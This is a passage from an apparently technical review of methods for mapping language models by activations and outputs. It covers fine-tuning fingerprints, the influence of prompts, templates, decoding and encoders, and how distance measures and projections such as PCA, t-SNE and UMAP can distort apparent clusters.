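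The high score for activations did not depend on LoRA. When Xu and colleagues trained all the weights of the Llama models, the silhouette score was 0.63. They also tried three preference datasets, which are used to train a model to favour one answer over another, and the score rose to 0.93.

Differences in training settings mattered more, especially in learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. When the three models in each domain had learning rates of 0.00001, 0.0001 and 0.0004, the average silhouette score fell to 0.38, and Qwen's fell to 0.23. Varying the number of training examples from 100 to 10,000 left the average at 0.62, and varying the number of passes through the data from one to three gave 0.57. Developers of public models choose their own learning rates, so those models are likely to form looser clusters than the models in the main experiment.

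### Why empty prompts work

A prompt with no content can reveal what a model was trained on. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found the same effect with ordinary web text. They averaged the activation differences between fine-tuned models and their base models over the first few tokens of 10,000 unrelated passages, then identified the tokens that the averages most resembled. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, these tokens included "culinary".

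An AI agent given this information tried to work out what each of 33 models had been trained on. With five test prompts, it identified at least the broad subject of the training data for 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can improve its predictions by favouring text about cakes whatever the prompt. To test this, they replaced the part of the activations that lay along the average difference with the base model's values. This worsened predictions of the fine-tuning data in all three models. Predictions of unrelated text improved in Qwen and Llama but not in Gemma, where replacing activations was generally disruptive.

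The effect weakens when the training data are less uniform. Mixing in one unrelated passage for every ten training examples reduced it a lot, and broad training on chat data left little or no trace.

This suggests a limit on Delta Activations, because each model in the main experiment trained on a single narrow dataset. Xu and colleagues also tried a more varied collection, five parts of the Tulu v2 instruction data that included open-ended conversations and step-by-step reasoning. The silhouette score was 0.41, lower than for the five domains but far above the 0.08 for output vectors.

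### Mixing two datasets

Xu and colleagues also tested whether the vectors are additive. They trained models on two domains at once and compared each model's vector with the vectors of two single-domain models and with the sum of those two vectors. For the model trained on mathematics and common sense, the similarity was 0.58 and 0.48 with the separate vectors and 0.65 with their sum. The sum was the closest match for all ten pairs of domains.

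The sum's advantage was sometimes small. For mathematics and programming, the sum scored 0.73, mathematics alone scored 0.70, and programming alone scored 0.27. The mixture seems to lie mostly in the direction of mathematics.

The test also can't distinguish a sum from an average if it uses cosine similarity, as the paper does elsewhere to compare vectors, because the two point in the same direction. It supports the claim that a mixture moves a model in a direction between those of its parts, but doesn't show that the two effects add up in full.

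### What subtracting the base removes

A little algebra shows what Delta Activations can say about family and data. Take a model with base b, fine-tuning dataset d and random seed s, and let h be its average activation vector on the probe prompts. This vector can be split into

h = μ + B_b + D_d + I_bd + ε_bds

- μ is a constant shared by all models.
- B_b is the effect of the base model.
- D_d is the effect of the fine-tuning data that is the same for every base.
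- I_bd is the interaction, the part of the data's effect that depends on the base.
- ε_bds is noise from the random seed.

The base model itself has had no fine-tuning, so its vector is just μ + B_b. Subtracting it leaves

v = D_d + I_bd + ε_bds

The base effect is gone, however large it was. Now compare two models with the same fine-tuning data but different bases, b and c. Without subtraction, the difference between their vectors is

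(B_b − B_c) + (I_bd − I_cd) + noise

Subtraction removes the first bracket. This moves two models fine-tuned on the same data much closer together if their base models differ a lot. It doesn't change the distance between two models with the same base and different data, because B_b cancels out even without subtraction.

For this reason, grouping by data is partly built into the method. A clean cluster of mathematics models from several bases would show that mathematics data changes those bases in similar ways, but not that data matters more than family, because the researcher has removed the main effect of family before measuring anything.

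The three main pools can't settle the question either, because every model in a pool has the same base. Subtracting that base doesn't change the straight-line distances between models, but it can change the cosine distances because it moves the point from which the angles are measured.

Subtraction does not remove every effect of the base model, though. Fine-tuning on any data might push Qwen models one way and Llama models another. This push is part of the interaction, so it stays in the vectors and could still group the models by family. Clustering by family after subtraction is therefore a stronger finding than clustering by data.

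Xu and colleagues ran two small tests with more than one base model. In the first, they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the five domains, which gave ten models. The models clustered cleanly by domain, with a silhouette score of 0.39, so the interaction and noise terms were small enough for the shared data effect to show.

The second test compared Llama 3.1 8B with Llama 3.2 1B. Their activation vectors have different numbers of dimensions, so the researchers replaced activations with a measure called Delta Meaning. They sampled 20 continuations of each probe prompt, scored how well each model predicted them, and subtracted the base model's scores. Four of the five domains formed clusters, and the silhouette score was 0.32.

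These tests are encouraging, but they cover only ten models, and all the bases are Llama models from Meta. Activations from Llama and Qwen would be harder to compare, even if the vectors had the same length, because entries in the same position have no shared meaning. Measures based on predicted text avoid that problem, but Xu and colleagues did not try them on bases from different developers.

Subtracting the base model makes sense when studying what a round of fine-tuning changed. A study of whether family or data has more influence on a model's behaviour should keep the base, because users interact with the whole model.

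### Domain or dataset?

Another weakness of the main experiment is that each domain had only one dataset. All three medical models, for instance, trained on questions from PubMedQA, a collection based on abstracts of medical papers. They might have clustered because of the medical content or because of the length or format of the answers.

Xu and colleagues also trained eight medical models, two on each of four medical datasets. With the dataset as the label, the silhouette score was 0.66, so models trained on different medical datasets separated about as cleanly as the five domains had. The vectors clearly reflect more than the broad subject of the training data.

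Rane (2026), in *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, tested whether such vectors also reflect the subject of the training data. He trained 36 LoRA adapters on one small base model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, using two seeds for each of 18 datasets. The datasets covered five domains (medicine, programming, mathematics, non-English text and stories). Nearly all the adapters had a training budget of 1.5 million tokens.

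For each adapter, Rane computed three vectors:

- The weight vector had 48 numbers, which described the size of the changes in different parts of the network but not their direction.
- The activation vector had 78 numbers, mostly the average size and spread of the activations at each layer.
- The output vector had 455 numbers, which covered the length and word choice of the answers, the model's uncertainty, and the average text-encoder vector.

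The activations and outputs came from 200 neutral prompts, such as "Describe your morning routine."

For each dataset, Rane then held out both of its adapters, trained a simple classifier on all the others, and used it to predict the domain of the two held-out adapters. The classifier could not succeed by recognising the dataset, because it was trained on no adapters from that dataset. Rane settled on this procedure before training any adapters.

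| Vector | Correct domain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 42% | 19% to 64% |
| Activations | 61% | 42% to 81% |
| Outputs | 64% | 42% to 86% |
| Chance | 20% | |

Two adapters trained on the same data are not independent, so Rane computed the intervals by drawing whole datasets at random, with repeats, and recalculating the accuracy each time. The interval for weights includes 20%, so that result could be due to chance. The results for activations and outputs are clearly better than chance, but they differ by only one adapter out of 36, which is far too little to say which is better.

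So part of the signal reflects the domain and carries over to new datasets, but the signal of the dataset is much stronger. Given one adapter from each dataset, the classifier matched the other adapter to its dataset every time with weights or activations, and 94% of the time with outputs. When Rane added adapters trained on new samples from the same datasets, accuracy was at least 98% for all three vectors.

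The errors also suggest that the two better vectors capture different information. The classifier labelled four of the eight medical adapters as stories when it used activations. It didn't make this mistake when it used outputs, where it most often confused programming and mathematics.

The weight vectors were sensitive to training settings, much as Delta Activations were to the learning rate. Rane trained five adapters, one for each domain, with a rank of 64 instead of 16, and the classifier labelled all five as medical.

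### Why a classifier can succeed where clustering fails

Rane's result for outputs appears to conflict with the silhouette score of 0.09 that Xu and colleagues found. The choice of text encoder can't explain the difference, because both studies used the same one, and Rane's classifier reached 61% using only its vectors.

Rane's explanation is that the output vectors contain information about the domain but vary more in other ways. A classifier trained on labelled examples can detect a faint signal, as in the system-prompt experiment of Helm, Ohata and Priebe, whereas a silhouette score is computed from every entry of the vector.

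Suppose each vector has 100 entries, all with random noise of variance 1, and the means of two domains differ by 4 in a single entry. The typical distance between two models is about √200, or 14.1, within a domain and √216, or 14.7, between domains, so the silhouette score is only about 0.04. But a classifier that uses only that one entry, with its boundary halfway between the two means, is correct about 98% of the time.

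This explanation is plausible but untested, because the two studies differ in other ways. Rane's 200 prompts asked for real answers, while Xu and colleagues' five prompts were empty, so their models may have had less chance to show their speciality in words. Running Rane's classifier on the outputs of Xu and colleagues' models would help separate the two explanations.

The example also shows why a classifier's accuracy is a poor measure of a factor's influence. The classifier almost always identifies the domain correctly, even though the domain accounts for only a small part of the distance between models. If a classifier can recover the fine-tuning data from a model's vector, then the data affected the vector, but the base model may still have a much larger effect.

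## What "the same task" holds fixed

How large the effect of a base model or a fine-tuning dataset looks also depends on the task. Researchers usually call a task the same when every model gets the same prompts. When they compare written answers, however, the task has four parts:

- the probe prompts
- the chat template, meaning the markers and standing text that a chat system puts around a user's message
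- the decoding settings, which control how the software picks each next token from the model's probabilities
- the text encoder that turns the answers into vectors

An experimenter can hold all four fixed and still have chosen a task that makes one factor look larger than another.

### Probe prompts

A prompt about one subject can hide what the models specialise in. Xu and colleagues computed Delta Activations with three kinds of prompts and scored how well the models grouped by training domain. The average silhouette score was 0.61 with generic instructions, 0.44 with Wikipedia text and 0.42 with domain-specific prompts. They think domain-specific prompts suppress each model's speciality. A legal model and a medical model both have to do mathematics when given a mathematics problem, which probably makes their activations more alike.

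Very short prompts also worked less well. Single words such as "Answer:" scored 0.45, and one-sentence prompts scored 0.59. Generic prompts were better than medical ones at telling apart models trained on different medical datasets (0.66 versus 0.53), but generic and programming prompts did equally well for programming datasets, at 0.67.

By contrast, Helm and colleagues found that questions about politics exposed political training data much better than off-topic questions did. The training data may explain the difference. Each of Xu and colleagues' models was trained on one narrow dataset, which seems to affect a model's response to almost any prompt, while Helm and colleagues' adapters were trained on a mixture of topics. Helm and colleagues also compared written answers instead of activations.

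The choice of prompts seems to matter less for the broad arrangement of many public models. Wu and colleagues computed their *LLM DNA* vectors once from reading-comprehension and common-sense questions, and once from sentence-completion and pronoun puzzles. The two sets of distances had a correlation of 0.78, so one set accounts for about 61% of the variation in the other. They also tried 600 prompts of 100 random words each. A classifier using the resulting vectors recognised related models with an AUC of 0.987, compared with 0.979 for the benchmark prompts, a difference well within the noise.

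Wu and colleagues argue that a poor set of prompts may obscure some relationships between models but is unlikely to create false ones. That seems too optimistic, because unrelated models might all answer a string of random words by asking what the user wants, and so appear related. The results also concern relationships between models rather than any particular behaviour.

### Nearly free generation

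Another option is to give the models almost nothing to respond to. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, did this with 16 models from four families. They wrote 36 openings without a topic, such as "Actually," and "Let's break this down.", and collected 16,000 continuations per model without a chat template. One of the 16 models, GPT-OSS-120B, then labelled the subject of each text. When two models from outside the study relabelled a sample, the main patterns stayed the same.

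The families wrote about different things:

- OpenAI's GPT-OSS models wrote about programming 27.1% of the time and mathematics 24.6% of the time.
- Llama models wrote more about literature (9.1%), psychology (7.6%) and philosophy (6.7%).
- DeepSeek models wrote about religion 4.6% of the time, compared with 2.6% for Qwen and less than 0.05% for GPT-OSS.
- Qwen models often produced multiple-choice exam questions, which Kwon and Zou suspect reflects exam data in their training.

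A simple classifier identified the correct model family from the text-encoder vector of a single continuation 80.4% of the time. Always guessing Qwen, which supplied seven of the 16 models, would have been right about 44% of the time. The classifier identified the exact model 49.6% of the time. Its training and test texts came from the same 16 models, so the result does not show that it would assign text from a new Llama model to the Llama family.

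Models within a family mostly had similar mixes of subjects, except for the two DeepSeek models. On a scale where 1 means identical mixes, the instruction-tuned and reasoning versions of Qwen3-235B scored 0.93. So different later training doesn't always change a model's default subjects much, although Alibaba may have used some of the same data for both versions.

Even with these prompts, the style of the opening affected the topic of the text. Article-style openings, such as "This article presents," led to more text about medicine and biology, while conversational openings led to more about mathematics and programming. Randomly dividing the prompts within each style made little difference. A researcher who used only one style could therefore get a stable result that another style would not reproduce.

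The topics a model writes about unprompted are also a poor guide to what it can do. GPT-OSS wrote about law less than 0.2% of the time, but Kwon and Zou note that it is not necessarily worse than the other models on legal benchmarks.

### Chat templates

Kwon and Zou left out the chat template because it can make models look more alike. They asked 14 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. With the template, most answers compared time to a river or a weaver. Without it, the models also compared time to mirrors, architects, currencies and shadows, and the answers were much more spread out on a plot.

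Wu and colleagues tested whether the template affects the recognition of related models. Leaving it out raised accuracy with all three of their text encoders:

| Text encoder | With template | Without template |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 91.9% | 93.0% |
| MPNet | 93.2% | 95.8% |
| BGE | 93.4% | 94.5% |

These gains are weak evidence because they are smaller than the standard deviations across random seeds, which were about 5 percentage points. Wu and colleagues still consider the comparison fairer without templates, because models without chat training have no template and continue the text.

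A template could favour either model family or training data. Models in one family often share a template, and its fixed text may make their answers more similar. But a format that matches the fine-tuning examples may make the effect of the fine-tuning data clearer. One of the training templates that Xu and colleagues list has the same wording as their first probe prompt, so their generic instructions may succeed partly because they recreate the start of a training example.

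### Decoding settings

The main decoding setting is the temperature. At zero, the software always picks the most likely token, which is known as greedy decoding. Higher temperatures give less likely tokens a better chance, so repeated answers vary more.

This variation adds to the distances between models. Let Z and Z′ be the vectors of one answer from each of two models to the same prompt. If their averages over many answers are μ and μ′, and their total variances are σ² and σ′², then

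E‖Z − Z′‖² = ‖μ − μ′‖² + σ² + σ′²

Averaging r answers per prompt divides the two variance terms by r. With one answer per prompt, even two runs of the same model have an expected squared distance of 2σ².

Different settings for different providers can produce a false family cluster. Suppose all models in two families have the same average answer, but the variance of their answers is 1 in family A and 9 in family B. The expected squared distance is 2 within A, 10 between A and B, and 18 within B. Family A looks like a tight cluster only because its answers vary less.

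Using one temperature for every model removes this difference, but the same setting can affect models differently. *The Geometry of Creative Variability* (2025) compared five decoding strategies. The choice of strategy accounted for 65% to 72% of the uncertainty in the outputs of two base models, and for 39% to 51% in instruction-tuned models. On a map that contains both kinds, the base models' positions may depend more on the decoding strategy than the instruction-tuned models' positions do.

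Decoding can also matter more than the wording of a prompt. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o-mini repeatedly rephrased its own output. Switching from greedy decoding to sampling greatly increased the number of different sentences it produced, while switching between two prompts had a smaller effect.

*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) describes a way to compare these sources of variation. The researchers ask a model each question with ten random seeds, and then in 30 wordings at temperature zero. They compute the standard deviation of the answers in each case, and the standard deviation of the models' average answers. If a model gives fewer than two valid answers, they leave its seed variation undefined, because a model that always refuses would otherwise look perfectly consistent.

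### Text encoders

Encoders capture different features of text. One that mainly captures subject matter could make fine-tuning data look important, while one that captures style could do the same for model family. An encoder might also represent text from its own developer's models differently, which is a concern because several studies use an encoder from the Qwen family.

Qiao, Ding and Fan (2026) checked this in *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models*, using answers from 32 models to 10,000 prompts. They encoded every answer with a Qwen encoder, then again with three others, none from a developer of the models under study. The rank correlations between the new distances and the original ones were 0.92 to 0.93. With the original encoder, 21 models had a nearest neighbour from their own family, compared with 19 to 22 for the other encoders. One Qwen model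 was unusually far from the rest with every encoder.

Wu and colleagues found somewhat lower agreement among their three encoders, with correlations above 0.75. They used only 600 prompts and compressed the vectors, which may partly explain the lower agreement.

These results make it unlikely that the overall map is a product of one encoder. But text encoders are generally designed to place passages with similar meanings close together, so they may miss the same differences. Any of them would probably place two long solutions that differ only in the final number close together, even if only one is correct.

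### A model and its prompt as one point

Researchers can also study the effect of prompts instead of holding them fixed. They can give every system prompt to every model and treat each combination as one point. Helm and colleagues made all 550 of their Fisher models from one base model, so they could show the effect of the added text but could not compare it with the effect of changing the base model.

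Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, made that comparison with scores instead of vectors. They gave 12 models ten versions of a request for uses of a plastic bottle, and collected 100 answers for each combination. Some versions added a strategy, such as taking on a creative persona, and others changed only the wording, order or spelling. The researchers then divided the variance in two scores among its sources:

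| Source of variance | Originality of ideas | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Interaction of model and prompt | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Repeated answers | 10.6% | 33.7% |

In the same answers, prompt and model matter about equally for originality, but the prompt hardly matters for the number of ideas. The shares also depend on how varied the prompts are, and ten near-identical wordings would probably have given the prompt a smaller share. Because Haase and colleagues used each provider's default settings, the model's share includes differences in decoding.

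*Two-Faced Social Agents* (Suresh, 2025) tested whether assigned personas separate in an embedding space. Suresh gave three models 15 personas, fictional students with low, middle or high socioeconomic status. Each persona answered 28 mathematics questions from the SAT, a US college admission test, under three levels of described stress. A text encoder turned the reasoning behind each correct answer into a vector.

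Suresh measured the separation by status with silhouette scores and PERMANOVA, a permutation test on distances. PERMANOVA's effect size, R², is the share of the total squared variation that lies between groups. The personas also answered 16 questions about preferences, such as their attitude to financial risk, and he analysed those answers without embeddings.

| Model | Silhouette, mathematics | R², mathematics | p-value, mathematics | Average effect size, preferences |
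|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | −0.003 | 0.0004 | 1.000 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.004 | 0.0020 | 0.120 | 0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.014 | 0.0043 | below 0.001 | 0.58 |

Suresh concludes that the models express a role when many answers are acceptable but largely drop it when only one is correct. This is plausible because a mathematics problem leaves little room for a persona. But the preference effects are measured with statistics other than R², so the two columns are not directly comparable. And on half of the preference questions, the status groups did not differ significantly for any model.

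The mathematics result also depends on treating every answer as a separate point. Answers to different questions differ in content, whatever the persona. Suppose the questions contribute a variance of 100, the status groups 1 and chance 4. Status then accounts for about 1% of the variation between single answers. If the researcher averages each persona's 84 answers into one vector, differences between questions no longer add variance, because every persona answered the same ones. The chance variance falls to about 0.05, and status accounts for about 95% of the remaining variation. A tiny R² for single answers therefore doesn't rule out clear groups of prompted models.

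GPT-5's p-value of 1.000 points to the same problem. With three groups and 1,260 answers, random labels would give an average R² of about 0.0016, four times the observed value. GPT-5 answered everything correctly, so each status group contained the same mix of questions, and shuffling the labels across all answers broke that balance. Shuffling labels only among answers to the same question would have been a fairer test.

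For Claude, the mix of questions may have had the opposite effect. Its high-status personas answered 91.1% of the questions correctly, and its low-status ones 95.0%. Since Suresh kept only correct answers, the groups contained slightly different questions, which could account for some of their separation. He repeated the experiment on Claude with 45 personas and 54 questions and again found a significant but very small effect, with an R² of 0.0013. He also kept only correct answers in the repeat, so it does not rule out this explanation.

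## From vectors to a picture: distances and projections

To draw a map of models, a researcher chooses a distance measure for the model vectors and then a projection that reduces them to two or three dimensions. Either choice can change which models look related.

### The choice of distance

Qiao and colleagues compared text encoders and also computed several distances from the same encoded answers. Their 32 models come from six families: eight Claude, four Gemini, and five each of GPT, Qwen, Llama and Mistral. Each model answered 10,000 prompts from 13 public benchmarks once.

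The mean per-prompt distance compares two models' answers to the same prompt and averages over all N prompts:

D = (1/N) Σ ‖eᵢ − e′ᵢ‖

Here eᵢ and e′ᵢ are the vectors of the two models' answers to prompt i.

The PCA summary starts from the same 10,000 per-prompt distances for each pair of models. It finds the weighting of prompts that brings out the largest differences between pairs, then gives each pair one weighted score instead of a plain average. Prompts count for more when some pairs agree on them and others disagree strongly.

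The Gromov–Wasserstein discrepancy compares two models without pairing their answers by prompt. For each model, the researchers made a table of how much its answers differ from one another. They then looked for the matching between the two models' answers that makes the tables agree best. The discrepancy is the mismatch that remains. If one model's answers to questions 1 and 2 were the same as the other's answers to questions 2 and 1, the discrepancy on those two questions would be zero. Because the method takes a lot of computation, they used only 256 prompts.

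| Distance | Models with a nearest neighbour from their own family | Rank correlation with the mean distance |
|---|---|---|
| Mean per-prompt | 21 of 32 | 1.00 |
| PCA summary | 17 of 32 | 0.92 |
| Gromov–Wasserstein | 14 of 32 | 0.77 |

To interpret these counts, one needs to know what chance would give. A model from a family of k has k − 1 relatives among the 31 other models, so a randomly chosen neighbour is a relative with probability (k − 1)/31. Adding this up over all 32 models gives

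(4 × 5 × 4 + 8 × 7 + 4 × 3) / 31 = 148/31 ≈ 4.8

All three counts are well above the chance average of 4.8, although only a permutation test would show how much chance results vary around it. Family therefore matters under every distance, but depending on the distance, a researcher could use the same answers to report that two thirds of the models are closest to a member of their own family, or fewer than half. The smaller sample of prompts may explain some of the drop for Gromov–Wasserstein.

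The mean per-prompt distance is the natural choice for testing whether two models respond similarly to a user's question. Gromov–Wasserstein distance is more useful when the vectors have no shared coordinates, for example because they come from different encoders.

Even two distance measures that both compare answers prompt by prompt can rank models differently. Suppose model A differs from model B by 3 units on each of two prompts, and from model C by 0 on one prompt and 5 on the other. By the mean per-prompt distance, C is closer to A (2.5 against 3). Helm and colleagues' formula squares the differences before adding them, which gives large differences more weight, so B is closer (2.1 against 2.5).

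Qiao and colleagues also sorted the models into a tree by mean distance. GPT-2 and Qwen 2.5 72B split off first, and several of the remaining branches contain models from more than one developer. A model's nearest neighbour is usually from the same family, but the larger groups only partly match the families.

The families also seem to be converging. The later a model's release date, the closer it tends to be to models from other families, with a correlation of −0.52. GPT-2 probably accounts for part of this trend, since it is the oldest model and the most distant from the others, at about 88.5 on average. The closest pair, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1 mini, is 6.8 apart.

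### Why a flat picture must distort

Suppose 32 models are represented by points that are all the same distance apart. Three such points fit on a page, as the corners of an equilateral triangle, and four fit in three-dimensional space. Each further point needs another dimension, so 32 points need 31 dimensions.

Any flat picture of these models makes some pairs look closer than others. With 32 points, the distortion is large. If the closest two points on the page are 1 cm apart, the farthest two must be more than 4 cm apart. A reader would see differences in distance that aren't in the data.

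Real models are not all equally distant from one another. But as de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) explain in their review of projection methods, *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, distances between vectors with many dimensions tend to be similar, and two dimensions cannot reproduce them.

A picture might still be useful if it only kept neighbours closer than other points. Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025) proved in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization* that, for nearly all patterns of neighbours, even this requires the number of dimensions to grow with the number of points, and clear clusters do not remove the problem.

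According to an older theorem that they cite, nearly all patterns of neighbours among n points need about n/15 dimensions if every pair of neighbours must lie closer together than every pair of non-neighbours. For 1,018 models, that is almost 70 dimensions. But most of these patterns are essentially random, with each point linked to about half of the others. Real collections of models have more structure and can be easier to draw, though the 1,018-model map still needed 42 dimensions to capture 90% of its variation.

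### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the vectors vary most. It subtracts the average vector from each vector, then finds the unit vector w for which the projections w · x have the largest variance. This is the first principal component. Each later component is the direction of largest variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. A PCA plot shows only the first two components, which keep at least as much of the variance as an orthogonal projection onto any other plane.

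Dropping dimensions can shorten a distance but never lengthen it. Two models that are far apart on a PCA plot are therefore at least that far apart in the full vectors, provided both axes have the same scale. Models that overlap on the plot may still differ a lot along a component it leaves out.

PCA also gives the share of the total variance that each component holds. If the two plotted components hold a low share, most of the differences between points are missing from the plot, whatever groups it contains. For 32 equally distant models, every component would hold 1/31 of the variance, so the two on the plot would hold only 6.5%. De Bodt and colleagues found shares from 5.8%, for human genetic data, to 49.1%, for cells from mouse brains.

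### What the first component means

A plot whose first component separates the families shows only that the largest source of variation among these vectors lines up with family, not that family matters and fine-tuning data doesn't.

In the earlier example of twelve models at the corners of a rectangle, the base model contributes a variance of 4 and the fine-tuning data contributes 0.25. The first component holds 94% of the variance and separates the two base models perfectly, but the second also separates the two datasets perfectly with only 6%.

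With more base models, the effect of the data can disappear from the plot. Six base models can differ in up to five independent directions. If each of these directions has more variance than the effect of the data, the first five principal components reflect the base model. A consistent effect of the data would then appear only on the sixth, which few researchers plot.

The first component also depends on which models are in the collection. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) found in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that a few outliers can dominate a PCA plot. If the first component separates families, adding a model as unusual as GPT-2 could make it mainly separate GPT-2 from the other models.

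The behaviour of interest, such as how often models refuse a request, may also lie on a component with only 2% of the variance.

### Multidimensional scaling

Because multidimensional scaling (MDS) needs only distances, it also works when they do not come from a single set of coordinates. Classical MDS squares the distances and applies double centring. If D² is the table of squared distances and J is the matrix that subtracts averages, then

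B = −½ J D² J

For straight-line distances, B contains the dot products between the centred vectors. Its two leading eigenvectors, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue, give the plot's coordinates. The plot is the same as a PCA plot, except that it may be mirrored. Working with B is convenient for data like Qiao and colleagues', because a 32 by 32 table is much easier to handle than 32 vectors with about 41 million entries each.

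The main map uses metric MDS, the version that minimises the squared errors in the distances. Unlike PCA, which can only shorten distances, metric MDS can also lengthen them. The result can also depend on the points' starting positions.

Metric MDS counts errors in all distances, long and short, so it is a reasonable way to show the broad arrangement of models. It does badly when the distances are nearly equal. In the genetic data that de Bodt and colleagues plotted, it produced a disc with the populations only weakly separated, while t-SNE and UMAP showed them as clear clusters.

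### t-SNE

The method called t-SNE, short for t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding, gives up on most distances and concentrates on neighbours. It works in three steps:

1. For each model i, turn its distances d to the other models into probabilities, with p(j|i) proportional to exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²). Nearby models get high probabilities and distant ones get almost none. Averaging p(j|i) and p(i|j), and rescaling, gives one value pᵢⱼ for each pair.
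2. Give each pair of points on the page a similarity qᵢⱼ, proportional to 1/(1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²), where y is a position on the page.
3. Move the points to reduce Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ/qᵢⱼ), the KL divergence between the two sets of similarities.

The researcher sets the perplexity, roughly the number of neighbours that each point should have, and the method adjusts every σᵢ to match. The sum in step 3 is large when two neighbours end up far apart, but it hardly depends on the exact distance between two unrelated models. Because σᵢ is larger where models are sparse, a loose group and a tight group can appear about the same size in the picture.

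Linderman and Steinerberger (2017) showed in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably* that t-SNE recovers clusters that are well separated in the original data. This is a good reason to use the method, but clusters in a t-SNE plot are much weaker evidence that the original data has well-separated clusters, because the plot does not show how well separated they were.

Bergam and colleagues trace this problem to step 1, where adding the same constant C to every squared distance multiplies every term by exp(−C / 2σᵢ²). This factor cancels when the terms are rescaled to add up to 1, so the plot stays the same.

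Suppose models in the same family are 1 unit apart and models in different families are 3 units apart. The silhouette score is (3 − 1)/3, or 0.67. Adding 100 to every squared distance increases the distances to 10.05 and 10.44 and lowers the score to 0.04. t-SNE can produce exactly the same plots from either set of distances.

Bergam and colleagues proved that for any dataset, there is another that gives the same t-SNE plot but has an arbitrarily small fraction of the original's silhouette score. They built one from real data on 2,638 cells. They also showed that 200 points whose squared distances from one another are equal to within 1% can produce very different t-SNE plots, depending on how those small differences are chosen. A silhouette score computed from positions on a t-SNE plot is therefore close to meaningless as a measure of how strongly a label groups the models.

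The groups in such a plot still reflect a real pattern, though it may be very faint, because every point in the counterpart datasets keeps the same order of neighbours. If all models' answers vary equally from one run to the next, the variation adds about the same amount to every squared distance and has little effect on the t-SNE plot. The plot can then reveal a family or data effect that random variation hides in PCA, but it can't show how large that effect is.

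t-SNE can make outliers look less extreme than they are. In a large collection, it cannot draw a point farther from the rest than about 3.3 times their width, however extreme the point is, and in practice Bergam and colleagues rarely saw a gap above 0.2 times the width. In a sample of 5,050 users of a financial service, PCA kept most of the 50 fraudulent users apart, while t-SNE mixed them in with the others. A t-SNE map could likewise hide how unusual GPT-2 is.

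A single point at the centre of the data can distort a t-SNE plot more than many outliers. When Bergam and colleagues added one such point to 400 points from two groups, it became the nearest neighbour of most of them, and the groups disappeared from the t-SNE plot, though the PCA plot still showed both. A merged model that lies between several families might have a similar effect on a map of models.

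The positions of the groups are also unstable. Kielian, Dodhia and colleagues (2026), in *Are All Models Multimodal?*, plotted the same 17,000 vectors six times, using three random seeds and two perplexities. The vectors were token embeddings from Gemma 2 2B and similar vectors that adapters made from speech, so the test concerns parts of a model's input rather than whole models.

All six runs showed the same three groups. The mix of vector types among a point's ten nearest neighbours changed by at most 5.25 percentage points between runs. But the distances between group centres had an average rank correlation of only 0.42 between runs, and in one case 0.05, so two groups that looked especially close in one run might have looked far apart in the next.

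These runs began from random positions, which probably made the layouts less stable than necessary. Many current programs start from a PCA plot instead. That makes the layout more repeatable, but the method still isn't designed to preserve distances between groups.

### UMAP

UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) also focuses on neighbours. It links each model to its k nearest neighbours, weights each link, and arranges the points so that linked models attract each other while all models repel each other. It does this by minimising the cross-entropy, a measure of mismatch, between the link weights and the closeness of the points on the page.

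De Bodt and colleagues describe t-SNE and UMAP as closely related methods that differ mainly in the strength of these forces. UMAP's stronger attraction produces tighter, more sharply separated clusters, so a cleaner-looking UMAP plot is not evidence of cleaner groups in the data. In tests by Bergam and colleagues, UMAP shared most of t-SNE's weaknesses in milder form. Its plots of the real cells and their barely clustered counterpart looked much alike, although the clusters changed position, and a single central point did less harm than it did with t-SNE.

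The number of neighbours matters a lot in a small collection. Qiao and colleagues set it to five for UMAP and used a perplexity of five for t-SNE. Every family except Claude has at most five models, so a model in one of those families has at most four relatives. Both methods therefore had to treat some models from other families as neighbours. The families still formed groups on both plots and on the MDS map, so the grouping is unlikely to be a product of one projection. But all three plots used the same table of distances, so their agreement is not evidence that the distance measure was a good choice.

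### What may be read off each picture

| Picture | Reasonable to read | Not safe to read |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | Models far apart on the page really differ | Overlapping models are alike |
| Metric MDS | Rough distances, if the remaining error is small | Exact neighbours, or a meaning for each axis |
| t-SNE | Likely neighbours, and groups worth checking | Gaps between groups, their sizes, or how extreme an outlier is |
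| UMAP | Likely neighbours, and groups worth checking | Gaps between groups, or how compact they are |

In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) similarly consider t-SNE and UMAP suitable for finding neighbours, clusters and outliers, and PCA and MDS better for judging distances, density and how well known classes separate. Model family and training data are known classes, so t-SNE and UMAP are poor tools for comparing how cleanly a map of models separates by each.

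Their view of outliers seems to conflict with the findings of Bergam and colleagues. Their view rests partly on a user study in which people found outliers most easily with t-SNE and UMAP. One possible explanation is that a plot can make a slightly unusual point easy to spot and still hide how far away an extreme point is.

Jeon and colleagues reviewed 136 papers on visual analysis, of which 75 used t-SNE and 31 used UMAP. Researchers often used both methods for unsuitable tasks, and more than 40% of the papers gave no reason for their choice of projection. About half of the uses of PCA and MDS were also misuse. Of 12 researchers interviewed, three said they chose UMAP because a less familiar method might attract criticism from reviewers.

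### Plots as tools for exploration

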